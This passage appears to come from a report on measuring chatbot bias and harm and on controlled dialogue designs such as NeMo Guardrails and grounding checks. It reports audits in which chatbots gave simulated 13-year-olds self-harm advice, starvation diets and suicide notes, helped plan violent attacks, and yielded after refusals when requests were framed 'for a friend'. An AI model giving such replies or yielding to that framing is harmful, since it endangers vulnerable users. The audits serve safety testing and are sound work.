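Ordinary readers see more slant than either company reports. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Partisan resentment is an unlikely explanation, since supporters of both parties saw the bias. But the study came out before GPT-5 and measured perceptions, and readers may call an answer slanted because its facts suit one side. Many of the models could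 give more neutral answers when prompted to, so whoever writes a chatbot's instructions controls part of the slant. More users trusted the more neutral answers.

### Posing as vulnerable users

The most widely reported tests for harmful replies are audits in which researchers pose as people at risk. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Researchers sent 20 prompts on each teenager's subject. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that the chatbot gave advice on self-injury within two minutes and a dangerously restrictive diet within 20 minutes. After 72 minutes it had written suicide notes.

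CCDH then ran the 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's developer interface and classified 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying that the request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the chatbot typically warned against the activity but then gave a detailed, personalised plan anyway.

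The effective sample is smaller than the number of replies suggests, because a model that gives a harmful reply to a prompt once will probably do so again. If 32 of the 60 prompts had produced a harmful reply every time and the other 28 never had, the result would still have been 53%. The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to users who presented themselves as 13, but weak evidence of how often real teenagers receive such advice, because CCDH wrote the prompts to test for it.

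CCDH published a follow-up in November 2026, after OpenAI introduced parental controls and other protections for teenagers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of replies were harmful, and simple bypass techniques raised the share to 82%. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a simulated child appeared to be in crisis. The fall from 53% to 41% may reflect real progress, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the new audit was designed to test OpenAI's promises about notifications and emotional dependence as well as dangerous advice.

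In March 2026 CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots with accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten assisted users who were planning violent attacks. That figure is the share of chatbots, not the share of the roughly 700 replies that were harmful. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, and Character.AI went further and encouraged violence in seven cases.

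Few of these audits compare chatbots with people. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Moore and colleagues gave widely used models and licensed therapists the same clinically sensitive prompts. The models responded inappropriately about 20% of the time, nearly three times the therapists' rate of 7%, and did worst on delusions. Newer and larger models did not do consistently better.

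Moore and colleagues also found that the models' replies showed stigma towards people with certain psychiatric conditions, most strongly towards those with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia. This bias becomes harmful when the person reading the reply has the condition.

Conversation length also affects the results. Education Week (2025) describes tests in which chatbots responded well to short, scripted prompts with obvious warning signs. ChatGPT, for example, directed a user who mentioned cutting to mental health resources. Problematic replies were much more common in longer conversations, which were closer to how a teenager would talk to a chatbot. An audit that sends each prompt in a fresh conversation can therefore understate the risk.

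### When the fault lies in the product

A chatbot can fail its users even when the underlying model behaves well, because the operator decides who gets which protections and when. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. OpenAI applies them to accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17.

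The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "unacceptable risk". The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August and repeated the same prompts after the launch. In the second round, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered necessary. Some protections worked, some failed, and some did worse than before. OpenAI also updated the model in ChatGPT that August, which may account for some of the change.

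The clearest product faults were in the parental alerts and the age check, and better replies would not have fixed them. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute infers that the system responds to accumulated history and not to how serious a message is. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

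OpenAI disputes the findings. According to Fried (2026) in *Not safe for kids*, the company says that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours, and that estimating a user's age can take up to two weeks. If so, some of the problems the testers saw were delays, though a delay of hours still matters to a child in crisis. OpenAI also says its data show more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the period. That is compatible with the Institute's result, because referrals can rise while the chatbot still misses a quarter of the cases that need one.

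Fried also reports that ChatGPT generally did not give the Institute's testers instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This is hard to reconcile with CCDH's figure of 41% a month later, unless the two groups used very different prompts or definitions of harm. The Institute is partly funded by AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

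OpenAI and its competitors face lawsuits over such failures. Newsroom America reports that Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. Oregon and Virginia have also sued over sexualised images of children that xAI's Grok created.

### Small shares of a billion users

The table below gives OpenAI's estimates of the shares of weekly users who show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Golden and Aboujaoude, and more than a billion by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same.

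| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, of 800 million | People, of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The table counts people who may be in distress, whatever the cause, not people the chatbot has harmed. How many of them receive a bad reply depends on how the model responds.

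OpenAI reports large improvements from an update to GPT-5. The first two columns below come from hard test conversations that a model graded. The third compares live use before and after the update. For the last column, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

| Kind of conversation | Met the standard before update | Met the standard after update | Fall in substandard replies in live use | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
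|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests measured. They used an older model as the baseline, which explains some of the gap. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and track its performance, so the automated scores partly measure how well the model learned OpenAI's standard. The clinicians' judgement is better evidence that the replies improved. By that measure, the updated model still gave 48% as many undesired replies as GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, and 61% as many about psychosis and mania.

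OpenAI reports how much the rate of bad replies fell in live use, but not the rate itself. A fall of 65% could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.5 million ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning each received one relevant reply a week, a 3.5% rate would mean 52,500 bad replies a week, and a 0.35% rate 5,250.

Later models have not improved on every test. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.959 on hard prompts about self-harm, down from 0.987 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI says most of the declines between these two models were not statistically significant.

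### Why bias and harm are harder to count than falsehood

A grader who wants to know whether a shop accepts returns after 40 days can look up the policy. No such record exists for whether a reply to a suicidal user was good enough, so researchers rely on experts, and experts disagree. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two raters each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree on

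0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%.

Graders also disagree about political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar comparison by Anthropic. The models were more consistent graders, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

A grader can also apply the wrong rule consistently. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hard prompts about hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

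Whether a reply is harmful, unlike whether it is true, also depends on who reads it. A strict low-calorie diet may be reasonable for an adult under medical supervision but dangerous for Sophie, the invented 13-year-old in CCDH's audit. An auditor needs to know who asked in order to grade such a reply, and users in real conversations often don't say who they are.

Measuring rare problems requires very large samples. If harmful stereotypes occur in 0.1% of cases, a test of 1,000 cases will find one on average and has a 37% chance of finding none. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, would take about 380,000 cases. Only the chatbot companies have that many recent conversations. Averages over smaller samples can also hide the failures that matter most. Golden and Aboujaoude describe a test of five general-purpose models on mental health crises in which harmful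 replies were rare but clustered in particular models and kinds of crisis. The researchers who ran the test argue that developers should judge safety in this area by the worst cases instead of the average.

Even with millions of conversations to study, the automatic detectors used to find the relevant ones make mistakes. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly. A company that counted the flags would report a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

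## The case for limiting the conversation to prepared moves

An audit of a free-form chatbot can only sample its replies, because nobody can list everything a language model might write. If a chatbot uses only prepared replies, auditors can read every one. For example, a bank's chatbot might recognise 80 kinds of request and have a fixed 50-word reply for each. That is 4,000 words in total, and a lawyer can read them all before customers see them.

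Prepared replies are also cheaper to test. A fixed reply that is wrong is wrong every time, so one test question exposes it, provided the tester knows the right answer. A language model that answers the same question wrongly 1% of the time will usually pass. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error even once, the tester has to ask 299 times:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95.

The bank can then correct a fixed reply by editing one text, which changes nothing else the chatbot says.

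The same argument applies to bias and harm. If Brian and Ashley send messages that receive the same label, they get the same prepared reply. The chatbot also can't give Sophie, the fictional 13-year-old in CCDH's audit, a starvation diet unless someone prepared one.

This argument holds even if a language model makes fewer mistakes than the bank's own writers, because the bank cannot know in advance which mistakes the model will make. Rüdel and Leidner distinguish control from reliability for this reason. A company that relies on an AI system delegates the work and hopes for mostly good results, while a company that controls one decides at the design stage how it will behave. A bank has to account for what it tells customers about fees, so control may matter more to it than a low average error rate.

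### From fixed replies to flows that a model extends

In the oldest of these designs, the traditional systems that *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes, one component extracts the intent from the user's message, along with details such as an amount or a date. A second component, the dialogue manager, chooses the next state of the conversation from a finite set, and the reply comes from a closed list. Designers have tight control over such a chatbot, but it is rigid and takes a lot of work to build and update.

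Developers can loosen the wording of the moves, their order, or both. A mortgage chatbot might always ask about income, then the deposit, then the length of the loan, while a language model phrases each question to suit what the customer just said. A looser chatbot follows prepared flows where they exist and lets the model choose the next move elsewhere.

| Design | Next move comes from | Wording comes from | What people can review beforehand |
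|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies | Prepared rules | Human writers | Every reply and every path |
| Fixed order, generated wording | Prepared rules | The model | The order of moves |
| Flows that a model may extend | Prepared rules, or the model where there are none | Human writers or the model | Only the prepared parts |

Many chatbots mix these designs. In the commercial system that Rüdel and Leidner describe, a rule-based engine looks for an answer and records how well the answer fits the question. If a customer asks about chocolate with nuts and the engine finds only facts about chocolate in general, it marks them as supportive but not conclusive. The developer decides whether the language model takes over in such cases or only when the engine finds nothing relevant. The developer can also switch generation off for very sensitive information.

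The case for reviewing moves in advance is strongest for fixed replies and weakens further down the table. A bank that reviews only the order of moves knows that its chatbot will explain the overdraft fee after the customer asks about it, but not what the chatbot will say.

### From intents to canonical forms

Each of these designs has to match the customer's message to a prepared move. Traditional systems do this with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into fixed categories with labels such as `check_balance`. A classifier can only return a label from its list, even when a customer asks for something new. A developer can add a label for "other", which marks the request as unfamiliar but doesn't identify what the customer wants.

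Sreedhar and Parisien (2022), in *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had a language model write the label instead of choosing it. They replaced terse labels with short descriptive phrases, so that `check_balance` became "check balance in bank account". They called these phrases canonical forms, a term from research on translating sentences into logical formulas.

A model that writes phrases can handle a new request by recombining words it has learned. For example, a model that has learned to write "buy flight roundtrip tickets" may write "buy bus roundtrip tickets" for a customer who wants a return trip by bus, although that phrase was never in its training examples. A classifier can't recombine codes such as `check_balance` in this way because it treats each code as a single unit.

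To test the idea, Sreedhar and Parisien trained models on requests that included flight and restaurant bookings but left out bus and hotel bookings. They then matched each phrase the models wrote to the closest phrase on a list of correct labels. The largest model, with 5 billion parameters, identified 79% of the bus requests and 47% of the hotel requests. After further training on ten examples from the new subject, it identified 94% of each.

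A classifier trained on the same data would have failed on the withheld requests because their labels were not on its list. The test therefore shows that generated phrases can cover related subjects, but not that they beat a classifier with an up-to-date list. The difference was smaller on familiar subjects, where a standard classifier scored 88% and 91% on two collections of requests and the largest model scored 95% and 94%. The smallest model, with 345 million parameters, did slightly worse than the classifier on both.

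Generated phrases also failed in two ways. When Sreedhar and Parisien withheld commands for smart-home devices and for playing media, and the training data contained nothing similar, the largest model identified only 1% to 2% of them. Accuracy also depended on the exact wording of the labels. With the label "search tickets for flight one way", the same model got only 21% of the bus requests right, because it associated the word "ticket" with flights. Changing the label to "search for flights one way" raised the score to 79%.

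These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a current one would probably identify far more unfamiliar requests. But a chatbot that correctly labels an unfamiliar request, for example as "buy bus roundtrip tickets", still has no reviewed move for it until somebody writes one.

### How NeMo Guardrails handles a message

Sreedhar and Parisien later helped write NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA that builds canonical forms into a working chatbot. The toolkit sits between the user and the language model. Developers write their rules in Colang, which mixes plain English with elements of the programming language Python. A Colang file contains example messages for each canonical form, prepared replies, and dialogue flows that specify which move follows which.

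Rebedea and colleagues describe three stages: interpreting the message, choosing the next step and producing the reply. The first stage has two parts, a search and a call to the language model, which makes four steps in all:

1. The toolkit looks for the developer's example messages that are closest in meaning to the new one. It does this by vector search: a small model turns each text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the program picks the nearest. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a guide for developers, gives the number of examples as five.
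2. The toolkit sends these examples to the language model together with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation. The model writes the canonical form of the new message, at temperature zero to keep the result as stable as possible.
3. If a flow matches the canonical form, the next step comes from that flow. If none matches, the model proposes a next step, with the most similar flows as examples. A travel company that has written a flow for bus tickets might get a similar one for flights.
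4. The toolkit produces the reply. If the developer has written a text for this step, the customer receives exactly that text, or one chosen at random if there are several. Otherwise the model writes the reply, at a higher temperature.

In NVIDIA's example, the user types "Hello!" and the model returns the canonical form "express greeting", then also predicts the chatbot's answer. The toolkit keeps only the first line of this output. The prompt in the guide includes the instruction "Choose intent from this list", but nothing forces the model to follow it, and NVIDIA notes that the chatbot isn't limited to the predefined forms.

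Since the rules are separate from the model, a bank can replace its language model and keep its flows. Rebedea and colleagues contrast this with training, which needs large numbers of labelled examples and produces behaviour that the model's users can't easily change. But they recommend using flows and training together, especially for safety.

### A banking example

The script below would let a bank's chatbot answer questions about account balances. It follows the rules in NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*, but the bank and the wording are invented. The dollar sign marks a stored value, not a currency.

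```
define user ask about account balance
  "What's my balance?"
  "How much money is in my account?"
  "Show me my current balance"

define bot inform balance
  "Your account holds $balance at the moment."

define bot ask to log in
  "Please log in to see your balance."

define flow account balance
  user ask about account balance
  if $logged_in
    $balance = execute get_balance
    bot inform balance
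  else
    bot ask to log in
```

The first block uses examples to define the canonical form, and the next two contain the prepared replies. In the flow, `get_balance` stands for a program that the bank supplies to look up the figure. The bank's website sets the value of `$logged_in`.

Suppose a customer who has logged in types "How much have I got left?" The script doesn't contain that sentence, but the vector search should find the three balance questions nearby. The language model reads them and writes "ask about account balance". This matches the flow, so the bank's program fetches the figure and the toolkit inserts it into the prepared sentence. The model only interprets the question and writes none of the words the customer reads. If the customer had not logged in, the flow would have produced the other sentence.

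Suppose the customer types "Can I get back the fee you charged me for going overdrawn?" The script has no example of such a question, so the search returns the nearest examples it has, all about balances. Since none of them fits, a good model will write something new, such as "ask about overdraft fee refund". No flow matches that, so the toolkit prompts the model again for a next step, which might be "bot explain refund policy". The bank hasn't prepared a text for that either, so the toolkit calls the model a third time to write one.

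The customer may then read that the bank refunds the first overdraft fee each year. If the bank has no such policy, this is the same kind of hallucination as Cursor's invented login rule. The chatbot had a dialogue flow installed, which worked as written but didn't apply to this exchange.

The toolkit gives the bank better evidence than an ordinary chatbot would. Its history shows the canonical form beside each message, so a developer can search for forms that matched no flow and see which questions customers ask most often. If "ask about overdraft fee refund" appears 200 times in a week, the bank can write a flow for that question next.

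Small differences in wording can also make a flow fail to start. If the model writes "ask for balance" instead of "ask about account balance", an exact comparison won't match them. Rebedea and colleagues found that some models varied their wording enough to cause this problem, and suggest accepting phrases with similar meanings. The developer then has to decide how similar they must be. A loose threshold might let "ask about overdraft balance" trigger the flow for account balances.

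### Dialogue flows and checks in the same toolkit

NeMo Guardrails also checks messages and replies. Rebedea and colleagues' fact-checking guardrail prompts a model to answer yes or no to whether a given document supports a draft reply. Their hallucination guardrail generates several answers to the same question and compares them, since invented details tend to change between answers. Moderation checks screen the user's message before the chatbot handles it and the reply before the user sees it.

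A bank can use either these checks or dialogue flows alone. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, when both are present, an input check comes first, then the dialogue flow, then an output check.

NVIDIA's terms make checks and scripts easy to confuse. Developers activate a check by listing it under the heading "flows" in a settings file. In Colang, a check such as `check jailbreak` begins with "define flow", just as the balance script does. The 2023 paper groups the checks under "execution rails", but the current documentation uses that name for controls on the outside programs a chatbot can run.

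People can easily credit a result to the wrong part of the toolkit. In Rebedea and colleagues' tests, the configuration that blocked nearly 99% of harmful requests used moderation checks, so the figure doesn't show whether dialogue flows prevent harm. A scan in NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* is more useful here because it tested a sample chatbot with dialogue flows before moderation checks were added.

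### How the toolkit has changed

When NVIDIA launched NeMo Guardrails, it presented the toolkit as built on Colang and compared using it to working with "a traditional dialog manager". Dialogue flows were already optional, and NVIDIA has since added a second engine that can't run them.

The newer engine, IORails, checks messages, replies and the model's use of tools. It does this faster than the older engine, LLMRails, partly because it calls each check directly instead of going through Colang. In version 0.21.0, developers had to switch IORails on, and it rejected any configuration with dialogue flows, according to NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*. The recommended way of starting the toolkit now selects IORails automatically if the configuration contains only checks it supports. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* explains that a configuration with dialogue flows goes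 to LLMRails, which still runs everything.

Recent development has also concentrated on checks. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list key features of version 0.24.0 that include clearer decisions to allow, block or alter a text, a way to run checks without generating a reply, and a connection to another company's content scanner. None of the key features listed is a new way to write dialogue flows. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* calls input and output guardrails the most common kind.

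Colang itself has developed more slowly. NVIDIA rewrote the language as Colang 2.0, which can run several flows at once and respond to gestures as well as text. But NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still lists version 1.0 as the default and version 2.0 as a beta, and says the toolkit's library of guardrails isn't yet fully usable from it.

These changes suggest that most of the toolkit's users want checks, which they can add to an existing chatbot without redesigning its conversations. They aren't evidence that dialogue flows work badly, and the wider industry hasn't abandoned the approach. Salesforce's Agent Script, a newer language, combines fixed steps with a model's own choices.

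### Misread messages

A reviewed reply helps only if it reaches the right customer, and in NeMo Guardrails a language model still interprets the customer's message. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) add in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on its search for similar examples. If the search returns the wrong examples, the model has poor guidance.

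Errors in interpretation accumulate over a conversation, just as false replies do. If the chatbot interprets 95% of messages correctly and errors are independent, about one customer in seven will leave the intended path within three messages, even if every prepared text is perfect.

Some of these mistakes are harmless because the customer notices them. Someone who asks about an overdraft fee and receives an account balance will probably ask again. Mistaking one request for a similar one is more dangerous. If the bank has one deadline for disputing a card payment and another for disputing a transfer, a customer who receives the wrong deadline has no reason to doubt it.

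The main reply to this objection is that interpretation is easier to test than free writing. The bank can collect 1,000 real messages, have staff write down the correct canonical form for each, and count how many the chatbot gets right. Testing free writing would require someone to judge the accuracy of 1,000 different paragraphs. The chatbot can also confirm its interpretation before doing anything serious, for example by asking "Do you want to cancel this card?"

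The case for prepared replies is weaker for bias and harm. A fixed text treats customers alike only if the chatbot recognises their requests equally well. If the developer's examples are all in standard English, customers who write in a dialect or a second language may more often get the wrong reply or none. The bank would have to measure accuracy separately for each group to find out whether this happens.

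A chatbot can also interpret a message correctly and still give a harmful reply. Suppose a customer writes "I can't go on. What happens to my debts if I die?" and the chatbot labels this a question about debts after death. The prepared text about estates could be accurate and approved by a lawyer, yet leave the obvious sign of danger unaddressed. The bank can add a flow that responds to such messages with a crisis line and a human adviser, but someone has to anticipate the need and supply good examples of these messages.

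### Requests that no flow covers

The overdraft question shows that a few flows don't turn a free-form chatbot into a controlled one. To see how much this can matter, suppose that 80% of messages match a flow and get a wrong reply 1% of the time, while the remaining 20% go to the model and get a wrong reply 10% of the time. The overall error rate is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

About 71% of the errors come from the fifth of messages that match no script. Improving the existing scripts further would barely help this bank. It would gain much more from covering additional requests or stopping the model from answering freely.

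Developers can prepare a move for messages that fit no other move, such as "I can't answer that here, but I can connect you to an adviser." NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* lists settings that match messages by vector search alone, with a minimum similarity and a fallback intent. If no example is similar enough, the chatbot uses the fallback instead of having the model interpret the message. Colang 2.0 goes further by leaving the language model out by default. According to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, developers must add an explicit line to activate it, whereas in version 1.0 defining a user message activated it automatically.

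These settings answer the objection, but they remove the benefit canonical forms were supposed to add. A chatbot that accepts only close matches to its own examples has a closed list again. It can't produce "ask about overdraft fee refund" unless a developer has already thought of it, so customers with unusual questions get an unhelpful fallback message instead of a reply that might have been false.

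### Generated wording

A flow can match perfectly and still end in a false statement if the model writes the last step. Suppose the bank does write a flow for overdraft fees, with the next step "bot explain refund policy", but doesn't prepare the text. The flow guarantees that the chatbot will explain the policy, but the model may invent what the policy is.

The higher temperature at this stage also weakens the argument from testing. Rebedea and colleagues set the temperature to zero for canonical forms and next steps but to 0.7 or 1 for replies, which makes the wording more varied. A tester who sees one correct explanation can't assume that the next will be correct, so the bank again has to ask the same question hundreds of times.

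How serious this is depends on what the step contains. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, the flow prescribes "bot inform cannot answer" for a political question. The model has little room to state a falsehood when it only has to decline politely. Explaining a refund policy is riskier because the model can get the conditions, amounts and deadlines wrong.

Developers can therefore use fixed text where the facts matter and generated text elsewhere. In the balance script, the sentence is fixed and the figure comes from the bank's records, so the model cannot change either. This works well for facts that fit into a slot, but less well for advice that depends on the customer's circumstances, because the number of texts grows quickly. A reply that varies with ten independent yes-or-no facts about a customer could need up to 1,024 versions, and a lawyer could no longer read everything in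 advance.

### Wrong scripts and the Air Canada case

A prepared reply can be false. The chatbot's false reply in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was probably prepared, although a commentary on the lawyer Barry Sookman's website calls it a misrepresentation "by an AI chatbot" and contrasts the case with earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The decision doesn't support that contrast, because the Civil Resolution Tribunal made no finding about whether a rule-based chatbot or a language model produced the reply. It noted that Air Canada "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot". It defined a chatbot only generally, as an automated system that provides information in response to a person's prompts and input, which fits both kinds.

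Other evidence suggests that the chatbot followed a script. Moffatt used it on November 11, 2022, nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is consistent with the airline's later statement that its chatbot predated generative AI. When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. This suggests that the airline planned to edit stored text, though it could also have meant changing a language model's instructions.

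The tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers had no duty to check one part of the website against another, so the link to the correct policy was no defence.

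If the reply was scripted, the case shows a drawback of the consistency that makes scripts easy to test. Suppose 10,000 customers ask about bereavement fares before anyone notices the mistake. A script with the wrong answer misleads all 10,000, while a language model that gets the question wrong 5% of the time misleads about 500. The advantage of prepared moves depends on someone reviewing them, and again whenever the policy changes.

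In Air Canada's case, an employee with no knowledge of chatbots could have found the contradiction by reading the reply and following its link.

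## The case for tying free answers to documents and checking them

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a page on the airline's website. If the chatbot had looked up that page before answering, the airline would have had only one text to keep correct. In this approach, called grounding, a program retrieves documents relevant to the question, and the language model answers from them.

Grounding also suits questions that no script covers. In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions on subjects from tax to visas (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The guidance they asked about fills about 80,000 pages, as the Government Digital Service (2026) noted at the public launch. Nobody could write a flow for every combination of circumstances, but a language model can write a fitting reply from just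 the rules and the facts of the user's case.

Nobody has reviewed that reply in advance, so the developer adds checks on each draft before the customer sees it. If a draft fails, the chatbot can write another, say it can't answer or pass the customer to a person. When retrieval and the checks both work, customers get answers to unusual questions, and the only false statements left are those already in the documents.

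### How grounding works

The Government Digital Service describes how GOV.UK Chat works in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in an official record of the tool, *DSIT* (2025). The process has six steps:

1. The agency filters the website's more than 700,000 pages, mainly to remove those likely to contain personal data. About 100,000 remained in October 2025.
2. A program splits each page at its headings, which produces about 700,000 passages. A search can then return the few paragraphs on one rule instead of a whole page. A small model then indexes the passages for vector search.
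3. When a question arrives, a language model decides what kind of message it is, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer.
4. If the guidance can answer it, the program finds the passages closest in meaning and moves the more current and relevant kinds of document up the list.
5. The language model receives the question and the passages, with instructions to base its answer only on them. It writes the answer and cites the pages it used.
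6. A second call to a language model inspects the draft. Only drafts that pass reach the user.

In the third step, the model picks from a fixed set of response strategies, much as a scripted chatbot picks an intent. GOV.UK Chat is therefore partly structured, even though it writes its answers freely.

If the online shop used this method and a customer asked about a refund after 40 days, the system should retrieve the returns policy, and the model should reply that the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. When the shop edits the policy page, the next answer changes too, and nobody has to update a script.

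### The wrong passage, or the right one misreported

Suppose the shop also has a page about Christmas gifts, which customers can return for 60 days. If the search finds only that page, the model will probably give 60 days as the limit. The model can also misreport the correct passage, for example by counting the 30 days from delivery instead of from purchase.

In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how often each kind of failure occurs. They asked ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia, each based on a single official page, and let the models search the web. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers switched off the search, gave it the right page and asked again. Every model then corrected at least 95% of its mistakes.

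The search logs show why the model failed the first time. On average, it had not searched at all in 34.5% of the failures, and in another 37.6% it had searched but not retrieved the right page. In roughly a quarter, it had retrieved the page and still answered wrongly, although it answered correctly when given the page directly.

This supports the view that current models can usually read a rule correctly once they have it. The method probably overstates their skill somewhat, because every question had its full answer on one page and some second attempts may have succeeded by luck. Finding the page was much harder. Retrieving documents once raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point over answering without documents, while up to three rounds of searching raised it by 10 points. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 78%, compared with 93% for five volunteers using a search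 engine.

Misreporting was also uncommon in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 to answer from retrieved text. The average score for faithfulness to that text was above 0.96 out of 1 in all six configurations. But GPT-5.1 also did the scoring and may have missed its own misreadings.

A chatbot that reports its documents faithfully can still give wrong answers if the documents are wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, filled a document store with both correct answers and common misconceptions. Grounding answers in this store raised the hallucination rate to 53%, from 23% without documents. Their remedy, a program that decides whether to trust the retrieved text, brought the rate back to 23.3%.

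### Checking whether the passage supports the reply

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. The shop's policy, "We accept returns within 30 days of purchase", entails that a customer can return something bought last week. It contradicts the claim that customers have only 14 days to return a purchase. It neither entails nor contradicts the claim that refunds take five working days to arrive. An entailment check should pass only the first claim.

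OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) shows how to check a chatbot's draft reply against a company's documents. A model receives the documents, the conversation and the draft, and scores each sentence of the draft 1 if the documents support it and 0 if they don't. The sample policy offers a full refund within 30 days of the order, a 50% refund from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. A draft that refuses any refund because the customer ordered "in the last 60 days" should therefore fail.

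A check can easily lack the facts it needs, as another of OpenAI's examples shows. The draft reply offers a full refund because the customer ordered the shirt within the last 30 days, and OpenAI labels it accurate. But neither the policy nor the conversation contains the order date. Only the shop's order records could confirm the date. Without access to them, a check has to either block a reply that may be correct or let through an unsupported claim.

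A weaker check looks only for contradictions. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), grounded answers scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on a check of this kind, while answers written without documents scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict. Cursor's invented login rule might have passed such a check, since the company had no policy on the matter.

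Even a strict entailment check usually relies on the same search as the answer. If that search returned only the page about Christmas gifts, "You have 60 days" will pass the check because that page fully supports it.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

A self-consistency check needs no documents. Like the hallucination guardrail in NeMo Guardrails, it looks for details that change between answers to the same question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes another, G12D.

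Their method collects ten answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The method then measures how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the shop's chatbot has never received the returns policy. Asked ten times, it promises 60 days in five answers, 30 days in three and 90 days in two. The result is

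H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

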